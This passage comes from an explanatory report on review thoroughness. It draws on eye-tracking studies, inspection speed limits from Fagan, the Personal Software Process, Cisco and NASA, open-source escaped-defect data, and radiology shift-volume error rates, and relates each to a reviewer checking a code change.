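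Rarity is unlikely to be the main reason the doctors missed errors, because 22% of the drafts contained one, a far higher share than in cancer screening. The doctors may have trusted the drafts too much, or hurried because no real patient was waiting. Omissions are also hard to spot because nothing on the page marks where a warning should have been. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison groups that read more slowly, wrote their own replies or were warned about errors. Its miss rate comes from one small group of doctors in one simulation.

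### Applying the results to daily work

The experiments that assigned reading speed or target frequency give good reason to think that both can cause misses. They are less useful for predicting how many misses a particular workplace will have.

Feedback is one difference between many laboratory studies and code review. In those studies, people learn after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of answering "no". Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion in studies that gave this kind of feedback. They also describe experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. A code reviewer may wait months to learn that an approval was wrong, or never find out, so the effect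 may be smaller in code review than in the laboratory.

But some workplaces could see a stronger effect than the laboratories did, because their targets are rarer. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, while fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. The criterion shifted more when target frequency dropped further.

People also have different reasons to be careful in a study and at work. To explain why they found no vigilance decrement, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists performed very differently in the laboratory and the clinic. They also cite the psychologist Peter Hancock, who argues that experimental conditions create the decrement. Their trial took place in working clinics, which makes its result more relevant to practice, but they could not control how tired or busy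 the readers were.

The hardest part of applying these results is going from images to code. A radiologist looks for a mark that is visible somewhere in the image, but no single line of the refund code shows the double-payment fault. Ruth could find it only by working out what happens when two requests arrive together. None of these experiments measured how much halving the time impairs that kind of reasoning.

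## Recordings of where reviewers look

Total review time doesn't show how long a reviewer spent on each part of a change. Ruth could spend forty minutes on the refund change and give thirty-five of them to the page layout. An eye tracker records where she looked, so researchers can separately measure whether a reviewer reached a defect and whether she recognised it, the two factors that the detection formula multiplies together.

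### From eye movements to a coverage figure

Most eye trackers sit below the screen, shine infrared light at the reader's eyes and film the pupils and reflections. The reader first looks at dots in known positions, which lets the software match what the camera records to points on the screen. The software then estimates where the reader is looking, from 30 to 1,000 times a second in studies of programmers.

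Software sorts these points into *fixations*, when the eye rests on one spot, and *saccades*, the jumps between them. Researchers disagree about how long a fixation must last. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues (2006), in *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, counted any pause of more than 50 milliseconds, while Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, required more than 200. More lines count as seen when the threshold is lower, so coverage figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same threshold.

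Uwano and colleagues' software converted gaze into line numbers by locating each fixation in the text window, working out the line from the font size and line spacing, and correcting for scrolling. If Ruth's fixations land on 90 of the refund change's 120 lines, she has looked at 75% of them.

An eye tracker is better at showing which function Ruth read than which line, because a small error in gaze position can span several lines of code. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, discarded recordings that were off by more than 1.5 degrees, but at a viewing distance of 60 cm even that limit allows an error of about 1.6 cm, or roughly three lines. According to *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), a vertical offset can assign fixations to the wrong lines, and the correction algorithms tend to spread fixations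 over as many lines as possible. This spreading would overstate coverage.

For an image, researchers draw a circle around each gaze point to represent the area the reader can take in without moving their eyes, then add up the area inside the circles. A CT scan has hundreds of thin cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through, so the software also records which section was on the screen, and the circles from all the sections add up to a volume.

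The size of the circle is an assumption. According to *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, researchers have used a diameter of 5 degrees for flat images, but its own calculations for CT scans used 2.5 degrees, a circle with a quarter of the area. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* used 5 degrees to calculate coverage and 2 degrees to decide whether a reader had looked at a lesion, so a lesion could lie inside the covered volume and still count as never looked at.

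### Missed nodules in lung scans

Rubin and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, recorded where 13 radiologists looked while reading 40 lung CT scans. The researchers had added 157 artificial nodules to the scans, each 5 mm across. They counted any lung within about 3 cm of a gaze point as searched. On average, the radiologists took 3 minutes and 16 seconds per scan and searched 26.7% of the lung.

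Rubin (2015) reports in *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* that, on average, 75% of the nodules were inside the volume the radiologists searched, and that the radiologists reported 65% of those. The product, 49%, matches their average detection rate. Of every 100 nodules, they missed about 25 without looking near them and another 26 despite looking near them. More time or a better search path might have helped them detect the 25, but not necessarily the 26.

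The number of nodules a radiologist looked near ranged from 86 to 143 out of 157, and the share of those nodules the radiologist reported ranged from 47% to 83%. Two radiologists with the same detection rate could therefore need different help, one with searching the scan and the other with recognizing nodules.

The researchers had placed the nodules at random, yet the 27% of the lung that radiologists looked at contained 75% of them. The most likely explanation is that radiologists noticed something at the edge of their vision and then looked at it. That would also explain why 990 of the 992 correct detections were close to a gaze point, because people normally look at a nodule before marking it. The other 73% of the lung may therefore have received some peripheral checking, which a coverage figure does not include. Radiologists who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (r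 = 0.62), but 13 readers are too few to show whether the wider search was the reason.

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine had earlier divided misses on flat chest X-rays in a similar way. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that the radiologists they studied had never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed. Kundel and Nodine classed another 25%, viewed for less than 600 milliseconds, as failures to recognise the nodule, and the remaining 45%, viewed for longer, as wrong decisions about it. A review by Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, likewise found that wider coverage improved detection but that decision errors were the most common kind.

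However, the 600-millisecond cut-off is a convention, and a long look doesn't reveal what the radiologist was thinking. Someone who lingers on a nodule may have dismissed it as a blood vessel, or may have been studying the vessel next to it. Similarly, an eye tracker could show that Ruth reached the payment lines and Daniel didn't, but it couldn't reliably distinguish Ines, who recognised the fault, from Ruth, who didn't.

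People can look straight at something conspicuous and fail to notice it. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a nodule, into the last scan. Twenty didn't notice it, though 12 of them had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes this as the best-known of five radiology studies of people overlooking things they did not expect. The experiment can't provide a miss rate for real disease, because a gorilla is not a medical finding, but some of the other studies used findings that mattered, such as a large breast mass. A code reviewer who is checking names and formatting could similarly look straight at a security fault and miss it.

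### Finding defects in code

Uwano and colleagues gave five graduate students six C programs, each 12 to 23 lines long, and told them that every program contained one logical defect. The students had up to five minutes to find each defect. They usually read the whole program quickly before concentrating on particular parts, and looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review.

The researchers then measured how long each student took to look at 80% of the lines for the first time. When this first scan took less than 0.8 times the average, students needed up to 2.5 times as long as average to find the defect, and when it took longer, they found the defect faster than average. A careful first scan may help a reviewer decide where to look next, but the result comes from only 27 usable reviews, and students who skimmed may also have been weaker programmers. The study measured how quickly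 students found a defect they knew was there, so it is weak evidence about the chance of catching one in ordinary work.

Afterwards, the researchers showed the students replays of their own gaze and asked what they had been thinking. One student had assumed that some lines were correct "because it is written in a typical way". That fits Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers examine conventional-looking code less closely. Language models produce a lot of such code.

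Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, recorded 34 people reviewing short programs and also saw a quick overview followed by closer examination. People with more years of programming experience tended to find more errors (r = 0.62). The theories of visual expertise behind the study predict that experts need fewer fixations and less time overall, so a short recording with few fixations could come from a careless reviewer or an expert.

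### Reading code attributed to AI

Early evidence suggested that programmers look less closely at AI-written code. Al Madi had students write a Minesweeper game with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and with a human partner, and analysed the eye movements of 15 of them. They looked at each word or symbol for an average of 585 milliseconds when working with Copilot, 664 when watching a partner write, and 696 when writing the code themselves with a partner watching. The fairer comparison is between using Copilot and watching a partner, a 12% reduction, because people inevitably look at what they type. But these students were building a game with a 2022 tool, and nobody had asked them to review the code.

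Khojah and colleagues studied review directly by giving 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations four Python files each, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so the quality of the code could not explain any difference between the two groups.

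The label made people look longer, particularly at complex code. It added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to their time on a 25-line passage. It made almost no difference for very short or simple passages.

Saccade length did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, and conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on using saccade length as the measure. Most people would call reading a function twice more thorough than reading it once, but a second reading at the same pace doubles the time spent looking without changing saccade length.

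The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, and a label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time improved detection.

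Reviewers may be poor judges of how they review, which is a reason to be wary of asking them how carefully they read. Twenty of Khojah and colleagues' participants said that the label had not changed their approach, but they still tended to give labelled passages some extra attention. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) report that labelling a code patch as high or low priority changed how long 37 students spent on it, although the students did not mention the label as an influence. This second result is weaker evidence because the paper's account of its methods is partly inconsistent.

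### What a gaze recording can establish

Gaze recordings can show that a reviewer did not examine part of the work, but not that they understood the parts they looked at. Reading code requires looking almost directly at it, because letters a few degrees from the centre of gaze are too blurred to make out. So if a well-calibrated recording shows that Daniel's gaze never came near the payment function, he didn't read it. But Ruth could look at every line of that function several times without realising that two clicks would pay the customer twice.

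Additional body measurements may narrow this gap. *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension* (Hijazi, Durães and colleagues, 2022) combined gaze with pupil size, heart rate, the reviewer's expertise and the complexity of the code, and predicted review quality with 87.77% accuracy. That might be accurate enough to suggest a second look at a function. But the system infers understanding from signs of mental effort, and being wrong in about one case in eight would make it a poor basis for certifying a review.

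### Cheaper records

Few offices have laboratory eye trackers, but ordinary software can record what was on the screen. Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *GAZEAIDE*, describe a tool that uses a webcam to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. They have not yet evaluated how accurately it identifies individual lines during natural reading, and they say its records estimate exposure to code rather than understanding.

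| Record | What it misses | How to fake it | What it exposes about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened | Whether the reviewer read any of the file | Click on every file | Order and times of work |
| Time with the page in focus | Whether the reviewer was looking at the page | Leave the page open | Pace and breaks |
| Scroll log | Which of the displayed lines the reviewer read | Scroll slowly, or run a script that does | Pace and hesitation at each passage |
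| Slide-viewer track | Where in the displayed area the pathologist looked | Move across the slide at high magnification | Pace and search habits on each case |
| Webcam gaze estimate | Exact lines, and whether the reviewer understood them | Stare at the code without reading | Attention from moment to moment |

A scroll log is of little use without times. If Daniel's screen shows 40 lines at a time, scrolling to the bottom of the refund change displays all 120, so a log of displayed lines would record full coverage. Times would show that each screenful was visible for only about three seconds. Software for viewing digital pathology slides can similarly record which part of a tissue sample was on the screen and at what magnification. Magnification matters because the cells are too small to judge when the whole slide is displayed at once.

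A radiologist who scrolls quickly through a scan may still be examining it carefully. Drew and colleagues found that some radiologists ("drillers") keep their eyes on one area of the lung and scroll rapidly through its depth, while others ("scanners") search each cross-section before moving on. Rubin reports that drillers found 60% of nodules and scanners 48%. A hospital that set a minimum time for each cross-section could penalise the method that found more nodules.

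Review-tool logs are most reliable when they show that a reviewer did not open a file. If Daniel never opened a file in the tool, he did not review it there, and calibration error cannot affect that conclusion. He might have read it in another program, though, so a missing entry is a reason to ask him about it. An entry showing that he opened the file is weaker evidence that he reviewed it, especially if the organisation uses such entries in a coverage statistic, because reviewers then have a reason to open files without reading them.

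### The cost to reviewers

Detailed recordings of reviewers' attention can expose private information about them and their work. Albarazi and colleagues' tool keeps no camera video of a review and stores recordings on the user's computer by default, but they warn that the recordings may contain sensitive code, conversations and behavioural data. An optional feature also logs blinks across sessions. Hijazi and colleagues' method needs heart data, which many people would not want their employer to have. Khojah and colleagues did not release their raw data because it might have identified participants or their organisations.

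Even simple logs can be used against the people whose work they record. In an American malpractice case from 2020, a patient's lawyer used keystroke records to argue that a radiologist had been careless in spending 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a scan. A manager could make the same argument about a fast code reviewer, also without knowing how long the work should have taken. Reviewers may also read differently when they know they are being watched, so a trial with eye trackers could make an organisation's usual reviews look more thorough than they are.

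Much of the benefit doesn't require the employer to see the recording. Albarazi and colleagues' tool can fade the code a reviewer has already viewed. If Daniel saw just before approving the change that the payment function was still unread, he could go back and read it without anyone else needing to know.

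## Software records on lines per hour, batch size and escaped defects

Software teams have kept records of how fast people review code, how much they review at once and which defects escape. Because these records concern code, they are closer to the refund change than the experiments on medical scans are. The best-known speed limit in code review, about 200 lines an hour, also comes from them. McIntosh and colleagues used that limit to identify hasty approvals.

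### The origin of the 200-line limit

The limit goes back to Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, lists Fagan's rules. Four people should inspect the code. They should prepare at about 100 lines an hour and at most 200, then go through the code together at about 125 and at most 250. A meeting should last no more than two hours.

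At the recommended speeds, four people inspecting the 120-line refund change would each spend 72 minutes preparing and 58 minutes in the meeting, or more than eight hours in total. Ruth's speed of 180 lines an hour was within Fagan's upper limit for preparation but nearly twice the recommended speed.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) report in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* that Fagan's inspections found 38 defects per 1,000 lines in one IBM system, compared with 8 for unit tests. The figure of 38 reflects the whole inspection process, including the meeting and the extra readers, so it doesn't show how much the speed limit contributed.

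### Programmers checking their own work

The best evidence for the limit comes from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers usually write ten programs and record their time and defects. From the seventh program onwards, they review their own designs and code before compiling. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets from the course, with 371 and 246 programs. When programmers reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer, they found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Review rate still made a significant difference after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for each developer's ability and other parts of the process.

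Paulk's earlier dissertation, which also used data from the course, compares slow reviews with fast ones. The ranges below cover programs in C and C++, with and without outliers.

| Type of review | Defects found, faster than 200 lines an hour | Defects found, at the recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 42–44% | 52–55% |
| Design | 48–50% | 57–67% |

The difference for code reviews was statistically significant in both languages. For design reviews, it was clear among the C programs but could have been due to chance among the C++ programs (p = 0.14, or 0.06 without outliers).

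Whether a code review was fast or slow accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in the share of defects found. A model that used the exact review rate, programmer ability, program size and coding time accounted for 8% to 10%. The 52% average describes few individual reviews. Many found either none of the defects or all of them, partly because those are the only possible results when a program has one defect.

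Paulk found no review rate at which performance suddenly improved, which fits the smooth detection curve described earlier. He suggests setting a separate rate for each person, or choosing a rate by comparing the cost of slower reviews with the cost of repairing defects later.

The programmers also chose their own speeds. Careful people may read slowly and also do other things that help them find defects, and the controls for ability may not capture all of this. Finding defects could also slow a review, because the programmer stops to record and fix them.

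These programmers were also checking their own work. They already knew what each part of the program was for, so they didn't need the time that Ruth needs to understand a change by a colleague or an AI tool. But a programmer who misunderstood the task while writing the program could easily make the same mistake while reviewing it. So the percentages could be too high or too low for someone reviewing another person's code.

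Because the course's reviews came before compiling, its defect totals could include slips that a compiler would have caught anyway. Paulk also based the detection rates only on defects that somebody eventually discovered, so the true rates were lower if any defects were never discovered.

### Two industrial projects

Paulk also had records from two working teams. On one project, five programmers built 15 modules, reviewing their own work and then inspecting it as a team. They found a larger share of defects when they worked more slowly in design reviews, design inspections and individual code reviews, but the result for team code inspections was unclear. None of the team inspections kept to the limit of 200 lines an hour, so Paulk could not test that limit for teams.

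The other project maintained a high-reliability system and used Fagan's method. Of its 162 code inspections with at least one defect to find, 31 went faster than the 250-line limit for meetings. These fast inspections found 72% of defects on average, while the others found 61%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but it is no evidence that the fast inspections were worse.

Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one made little difference. That could explain why almost no problems appeared after release. It is a less convincing explanation for the inspection results, because defects caught by a later control would still count as missed by the inspection. The inspectors may have gone faster through code that was easier to check.

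### The Cisco study

In 2006, Smart Bear Software, which sold a code review tool, completed a much larger study at Cisco Systems. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives the company's account. Over ten months, 50 developers working on Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software used the tool for 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. The tool recorded the lines under review, the hours people spent and the defects they logged.

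The company recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour. It concluded that someone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all. The developers often worked in much larger batches. The totals give an average of 1,280 lines per review, although a few huge reviews could account for much of that.

Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the results. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the company's founder, Jason Cohen, stressed that reviews with the tool needed no meetings, printouts or stopwatches. A blogger who read the full account wrote in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that it seemed "a bit like a sales pitch". The conflict of interest is a good reason to doubt claims that lightweight review works well, but it gives the company no obvious motive to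 prefer one speed limit to another.

The more serious problem is the measure of success, which was defects found per 1,000 lines rather than the share of defects found. Suppose one change has three defects in 120 lines, another has three in 1,000 lines, and reviewers find all of them. The reviews were equally successful, but the first found 25 defects per 1,000 lines and the second found 3. If large changes at Cisco contained more routine code, reviewers would have found fewer defects per line in them even if they caught every defect.

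The speed limit has a related problem. AgileConnection reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, with higher rates only for reviews of under 150 lines. If they found exactly 15 an hour at every speed, they would find 75 defects per 1,000 lines at 200 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. A graph of defects per line against speed would drop steeply and then flatten, which can look like a threshold even though there isn't one. Faster reviewers would still find fewer defects per line, but the graph would not justify setting the limit at 500 rather than 300 or 700.

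The company also recommended spending no more than an hour on a review, a limit it derived from its maximums of 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour. But at that maximum speed, 400 lines take an hour, so an hour is the least time someone should spend on them, not the most. At Fagan's recommended preparation speed, the same code would take four hours. AgileConnection adds that concentration generally falls after 60 to 90 minutes. That could be a good reason to take a break, but the limits on size and speed are not evidence for it.

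### Notes from the author before a review

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author added notes before the review started to guide reviewers through the change. The company called this *author preparation*. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes.

AgileConnection gives two possible explanations. Authors may have fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. Or the notes may have led reviewers to check only whether the code matched the author's description, without asking whether the author had chosen the right approach.

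To decide between them, the company examined a random sample of 300 of the about 375 prepared reviews (15% of 2,500). It found many cases in which reviewers argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code, and concluded that the notes had not stopped people from thinking. The reviewers' activity is only indirect evidence, though, that authors had already removed the defects. Developers who take the trouble to write notes may also write better code in the first place.

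This finding makes defects per line harder to trust as a measure. The company treated a low number as a sign of poor reviewing when the batch was large, but as a sign of good code when the author had written notes. Either interpretation could be correct, but we can't tell which from the number alone.

Ruth might still benefit from notes on the refund change, especially if the author explained how the code handles repeated clicks. But if the benefit comes from authors rereading their work, a description generated automatically by an AI tool may not have the same effect.

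### NASA's inspection records

NASA has also kept records of formal inspections and used them to set rules for its engineers. Shull and Seaman (*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, 2008) collected data on 2,529 inspections from 81 projects. The inspectors examined requirements, designs and test plans as well as code, so NASA measured speed in pages per hour of meeting. NASA based its recommended range on an analysis of inspections in the early 1990s.

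Shull and Seaman compared inspections inside and outside that range:

| Period | Average defects found, within the recommended page rate | Average defects found, outside it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) | below 0.0001 |
| 1995 and later | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) | 0.5 |

The earlier records may include some of the inspections NASA used to set the range, so they may not be an independent test of it. The later records are a fairer test, but only 23 inspections kept to the recommended rate, too few to rule out a useful benefit.

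Shull and Seaman first found a significant benefit in both periods. They then learned that some NASA centres had recorded the total hours of everyone at a meeting as the meeting's length. A one-hour meeting of six people would have been recorded as six hours, making the inspection look six times slower than it was. When they corrected this error and removed some implausibly long meetings, the benefit after 1995 disappeared. They had also switched to a statistical test better suited to the data, so the corrections may not fully explain the change.

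Across both periods, inspections within the recommended page rate found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. A manager who wants to find the most defects per hour would then choose a faster speed than one who wants to miss as few as possible. Shull and Seaman plotted the results to look for natural thresholds and found no obvious ones.

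The records also don't support NASA's limit on meeting length. Inspections with meetings longer than two hours found an average of 23.6 defects, compared with 7.1 for those with shorter meetings. Some of the long meetings may have been several short ones. Longer meetings may also have covered more material, but they found more defects per page too, so the extra material can't fully explain the difference.

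### Escaped defects in open-source projects

Counts of defects found in review don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. McIntosh and colleagues therefore looked at escaped defects in three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release.

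McIntosh and colleagues calculated review coverage for each component. To measure participation, they counted changes that only the author had approved, changes approved without comments from other people, and hasty reviews. They cited Kemerer and Paulk for the 200-line threshold, which had been tested on people checking their own coursework, and applied it to open-source developers reviewing one another's work. The course data included time spent reviewing, but McIntosh and colleagues had to measure speed using only the time from upload to approval.

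In Qt 5.0.0, 87% of the components with escaped defects had full review coverage. This is weak evidence against review, because 90% of all components in that release had full coverage. It is more useful to compare how often fully reviewed components and other components had escaped defects, which the published counts make possible:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with escaped defects | Other components with escaped defects |
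|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Full coverage was associated with significantly fewer escaped defects only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK, the fully reviewed components had escaped defects more often. This may be because 98% of ITK's changes had a review, so many of the components without full coverage may have had no changes, and therefore few new defects.

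McIntosh and colleagues then used statistical models to account for factors such as each component's size, earlier defects and number of authors. Higher coverage was associated with fewer escaped defects in the models for Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but coverage added no significant information in those for Qt 5.1.0 and ITK. For both Qt releases, these results differed from those of the simple comparison.

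The researchers tested participation only in fully reviewed components, and VTK had too few of these to analyse. In both Qt releases and ITK, components with a larger share of changes approved without discussion had more escaped defects. Approval by the author alone mattered only in Qt 5.0.0, and hasty review only in Qt 5.1.0. Lowering the threshold for haste from 200 to 100 lines an hour made little difference.

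McIntosh and colleagues rounded every predicted defect count above zero up to the next whole number, so 0.1 became 1. This makes some of the published predictions sound more alarming than they are. According to the model for Qt 5.1.0, a typical component would have an escaped defect once 10% of its reviews were hasty, but because of the rounding, 10% is not the point at which a defect becomes likely.

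### Attempts to repeat the result

Krutauz and colleagues repeated a later version of this analysis on the original Qt data, then applied it to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. They compared the adjusted R² of models with and without the review measures. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of variation between components that a model explains.

Removing every review measure lowered this figure from 0.62 to 0.61 for Qt 5.0 and from 0.66 to 0.64 for Qt 5.1. It made no difference in four of the Chrome releases and lowered the figure by 0.01 and 0.02 in the other two. In most releases, the models without review measures fitted better than simpler, straight-line models that included them. A component's size, earlier defects and number of authors predicted where defects would escape much better than the review measures did.

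The effect of hasty reviews was particularly unstable. They were one of the strongest predictors in the original analysis of Qt 5.1, but Krutauz and colleagues found no significant effect in the same data. In Chrome, the effect was significant in three of six releases. The results vary because many of the measures rise and fall together, and researchers can reasonably differ on which ones to leave out.

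Krutauz and colleagues also used Bayesian networks, which map how measures depend on one another rather than treating each as a separate cause of defects. In the network for all releases combined, review measures were linked to escaped defects only through other measures. For example, changes approved without discussion tended to occur in components with many earlier defects, and those components went on to have more.

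The same network gives a 33% chance of an escaped defect for components with five or more reviewers, up from 20%. Components that many people work on probably have both more reviewers and more mistakes, which would explain the increase without extra reviewers causing defects. Silent approvals could similarly be a symptom of a troubled component rather than the cause of its defects.

A study of commercial software also failed to reproduce much of the original result. In *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, Shimagaki, Kamei, McIntosh and colleagues examined about 20,000 changes to smartphone software at Sony Mobile, where 81% of changes had a review. Coverage, hasty reviews and discussion length did not significantly improve their predictions of which components would have escaped defects.

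A senior architect at Sony explained that team priorities determined the order of reviews, so a small, unimportant change might wait a long time. All 25 senior engineers in a follow-up survey agreed that these priorities could make review time meaningless as a measure. Another architect described discussing complicated changes in regular meetings, where people could speak Japanese. The review tool would not record those discussions, so an approval logged without comments might have followed a long discussion.

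Other measures were associated with escaped defects at Sony. Components had more escaped defects when authors alone tested their changes, and fewer when more of the code came from inside the company. Shimagaki and colleagues also found fewer escaped defects where the size of changes varied more between revisions, which they interpret as a sign of effort to improve the code.

These results are evidence against judging reviews by the time from upload to approval. They are much weaker evidence against careful reading, which the logs don't record. The models could also hide a real benefit of careful reading. If careless reviews let defects into one release, researchers count those as "earlier defects" when they analyse the next, and so attribute the risk to the component's history.

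### Using the limits in practice

The evidence that slower reading helps individual reviewers is reasonably good. It comes from programmers whose actual review time and ability researchers could measure, and it agrees with the experiment on reading CT scans at double speed. But the benefit is modest. If a team's reviewers matched the course's averages for code, moving all of them from the fast group to the slow one would raise effective coverage from about 42% to 52% of known defects.

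The evidence for a limit of exactly 200 lines an hour is weak. Neither Paulk nor Shull and Seaman found a clear threshold, and halving the limit barely changed the Qt results. An organisation that records active reading time could reasonably use 200 lines an hour to choose which reviews to examine more closely, but not to decide which reviews pass.

Even people trained to follow a limit on review speed often exceed it. Most programmers in the Personal Software Process course reviewed too fast, and only 22% of the NASA inspections with usable data kept to the recommended page rate. An organisation that has a written rule but doesn't measure reading time is therefore unlikely to know how fast its staff review.

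The recommended batch size of 200 to 400 lines has less support than the advice to read slowly, because it is based mainly on Cisco's count of defects per line. Small changes may still be easier to understand. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes experts giving frequent feedback on small changes in areas they know well, which is very different from Fagan's inspections. These experts may be able to read faster than 200 lines an hour without missing more defects, because they already understand the surrounding code.

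Expertise may matter as much as speed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites studies in which defects were more likely to escape when reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well.

A better way to study these factors is to compare reviews of code known to contain a defect. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) does this for Chromium OS, an operating system project with mandatory review. The researchers searched 404,878 reviews and identified 516 in which reviewers had caught a security defect, then found 239 security defects that had escaped review. All the code in the comparison had a security defect, so clean code can't explain a review without comments. The share of security defects that reviewers caught can't be calculated from these counts, because the researchers found the two groups in different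 records and neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered.

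## Hospital records of radiologists' and pharmacists' workload

Hospital computers record when radiologists and pharmacists finish checking each case. Researchers have used these records to study whether people miss more when they work faster or handle more cases. Unlike most experiments, the records cover years of ordinary work, but busy and quiet shifts may differ in ways other than workload.

### Errors on busy radiology shifts

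*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers CT and MRI scans at a large American academic hospital from 2014 to 2020. Sixteen neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and spine, read more than 250,000 examinations. Quality checks found 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations.

The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 on shifts of up to 19 examinations, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts of more than 28. When the researchers grouped the shifts differently, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 examinations. It was lower on shifts of more than 90, but there were few of those. The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift.

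These rates are per examination, so the increase isn't simply due to busy shifts offering more chances for a mistake. An earlier analysis of the same hospital's database, Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues' *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (2023), does have that problem. Shifts with errors averaged about 47 examinations and error-free shifts 34, according to Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*. Shifts with errors would have a higher average even if every examination carried the same risk.

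Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes another analysis from the hospital, this one comparing individual examinations. The researchers matched 564 examinations with errors to 1,019 without, by radiologist and type of scan. The examinations with errors came from shifts averaging 50 examinations, and the others from shifts averaging 45. The gap was much smaller than in the comparison of whole shifts, but still statistically significant.

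The evidence for a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift is weaker than the evidence that busier shifts have more errors. Ivanovic and colleagues tried many possible cut-offs and kept those that separated the groups most clearly. That method would produce a cut-off even if risk rose smoothly with every extra examination. They also describe the highest error rate as 226% higher than the lowest, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. They estimate that a limit of 19 could reduce errors by 57%, but a fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is a reduction of 43%. If the average shift has about 34 examinations, the hospital would need nearly twice as many shifts to meet that limit.

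The researchers did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans or the length of the shift, which ranged from six to twelve hours. They suggest that busy shifts may have had more easy scans, in which case the true effect of workload would be larger than the figures show. If busy days brought more seriously ill patients, the true effect would be smaller.

The quality checks also found only a fraction of the errors. They covered corrected reports and a small random sample of examinations, and the resulting error rate of 0.24% is far below the 2% to 6% that other studies report for major radiology errors. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 scans that trainees had reported and disagreed with 14.5% of the reports. In 5.6% of cases, the disagreement could have changed the patient's treatment. Trainees probably make more errors than specialists,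 but reviewing every scan also finds more errors. If colleagues at Ivanovic's hospital were more likely to notice mistakes from busy shifts, those shifts would appear more dangerous than they were.

### Difficult scans and skilled readers

In the matched comparison, radiologists spent an average of 16.3 minutes on examinations with errors and 14.8 minutes on those without. Longer times were still associated with errors after the researchers accounted for shift volume, weekend work and other factors. The association was clear on weekdays but not at weekends, when there were fewer examinations to analyse.

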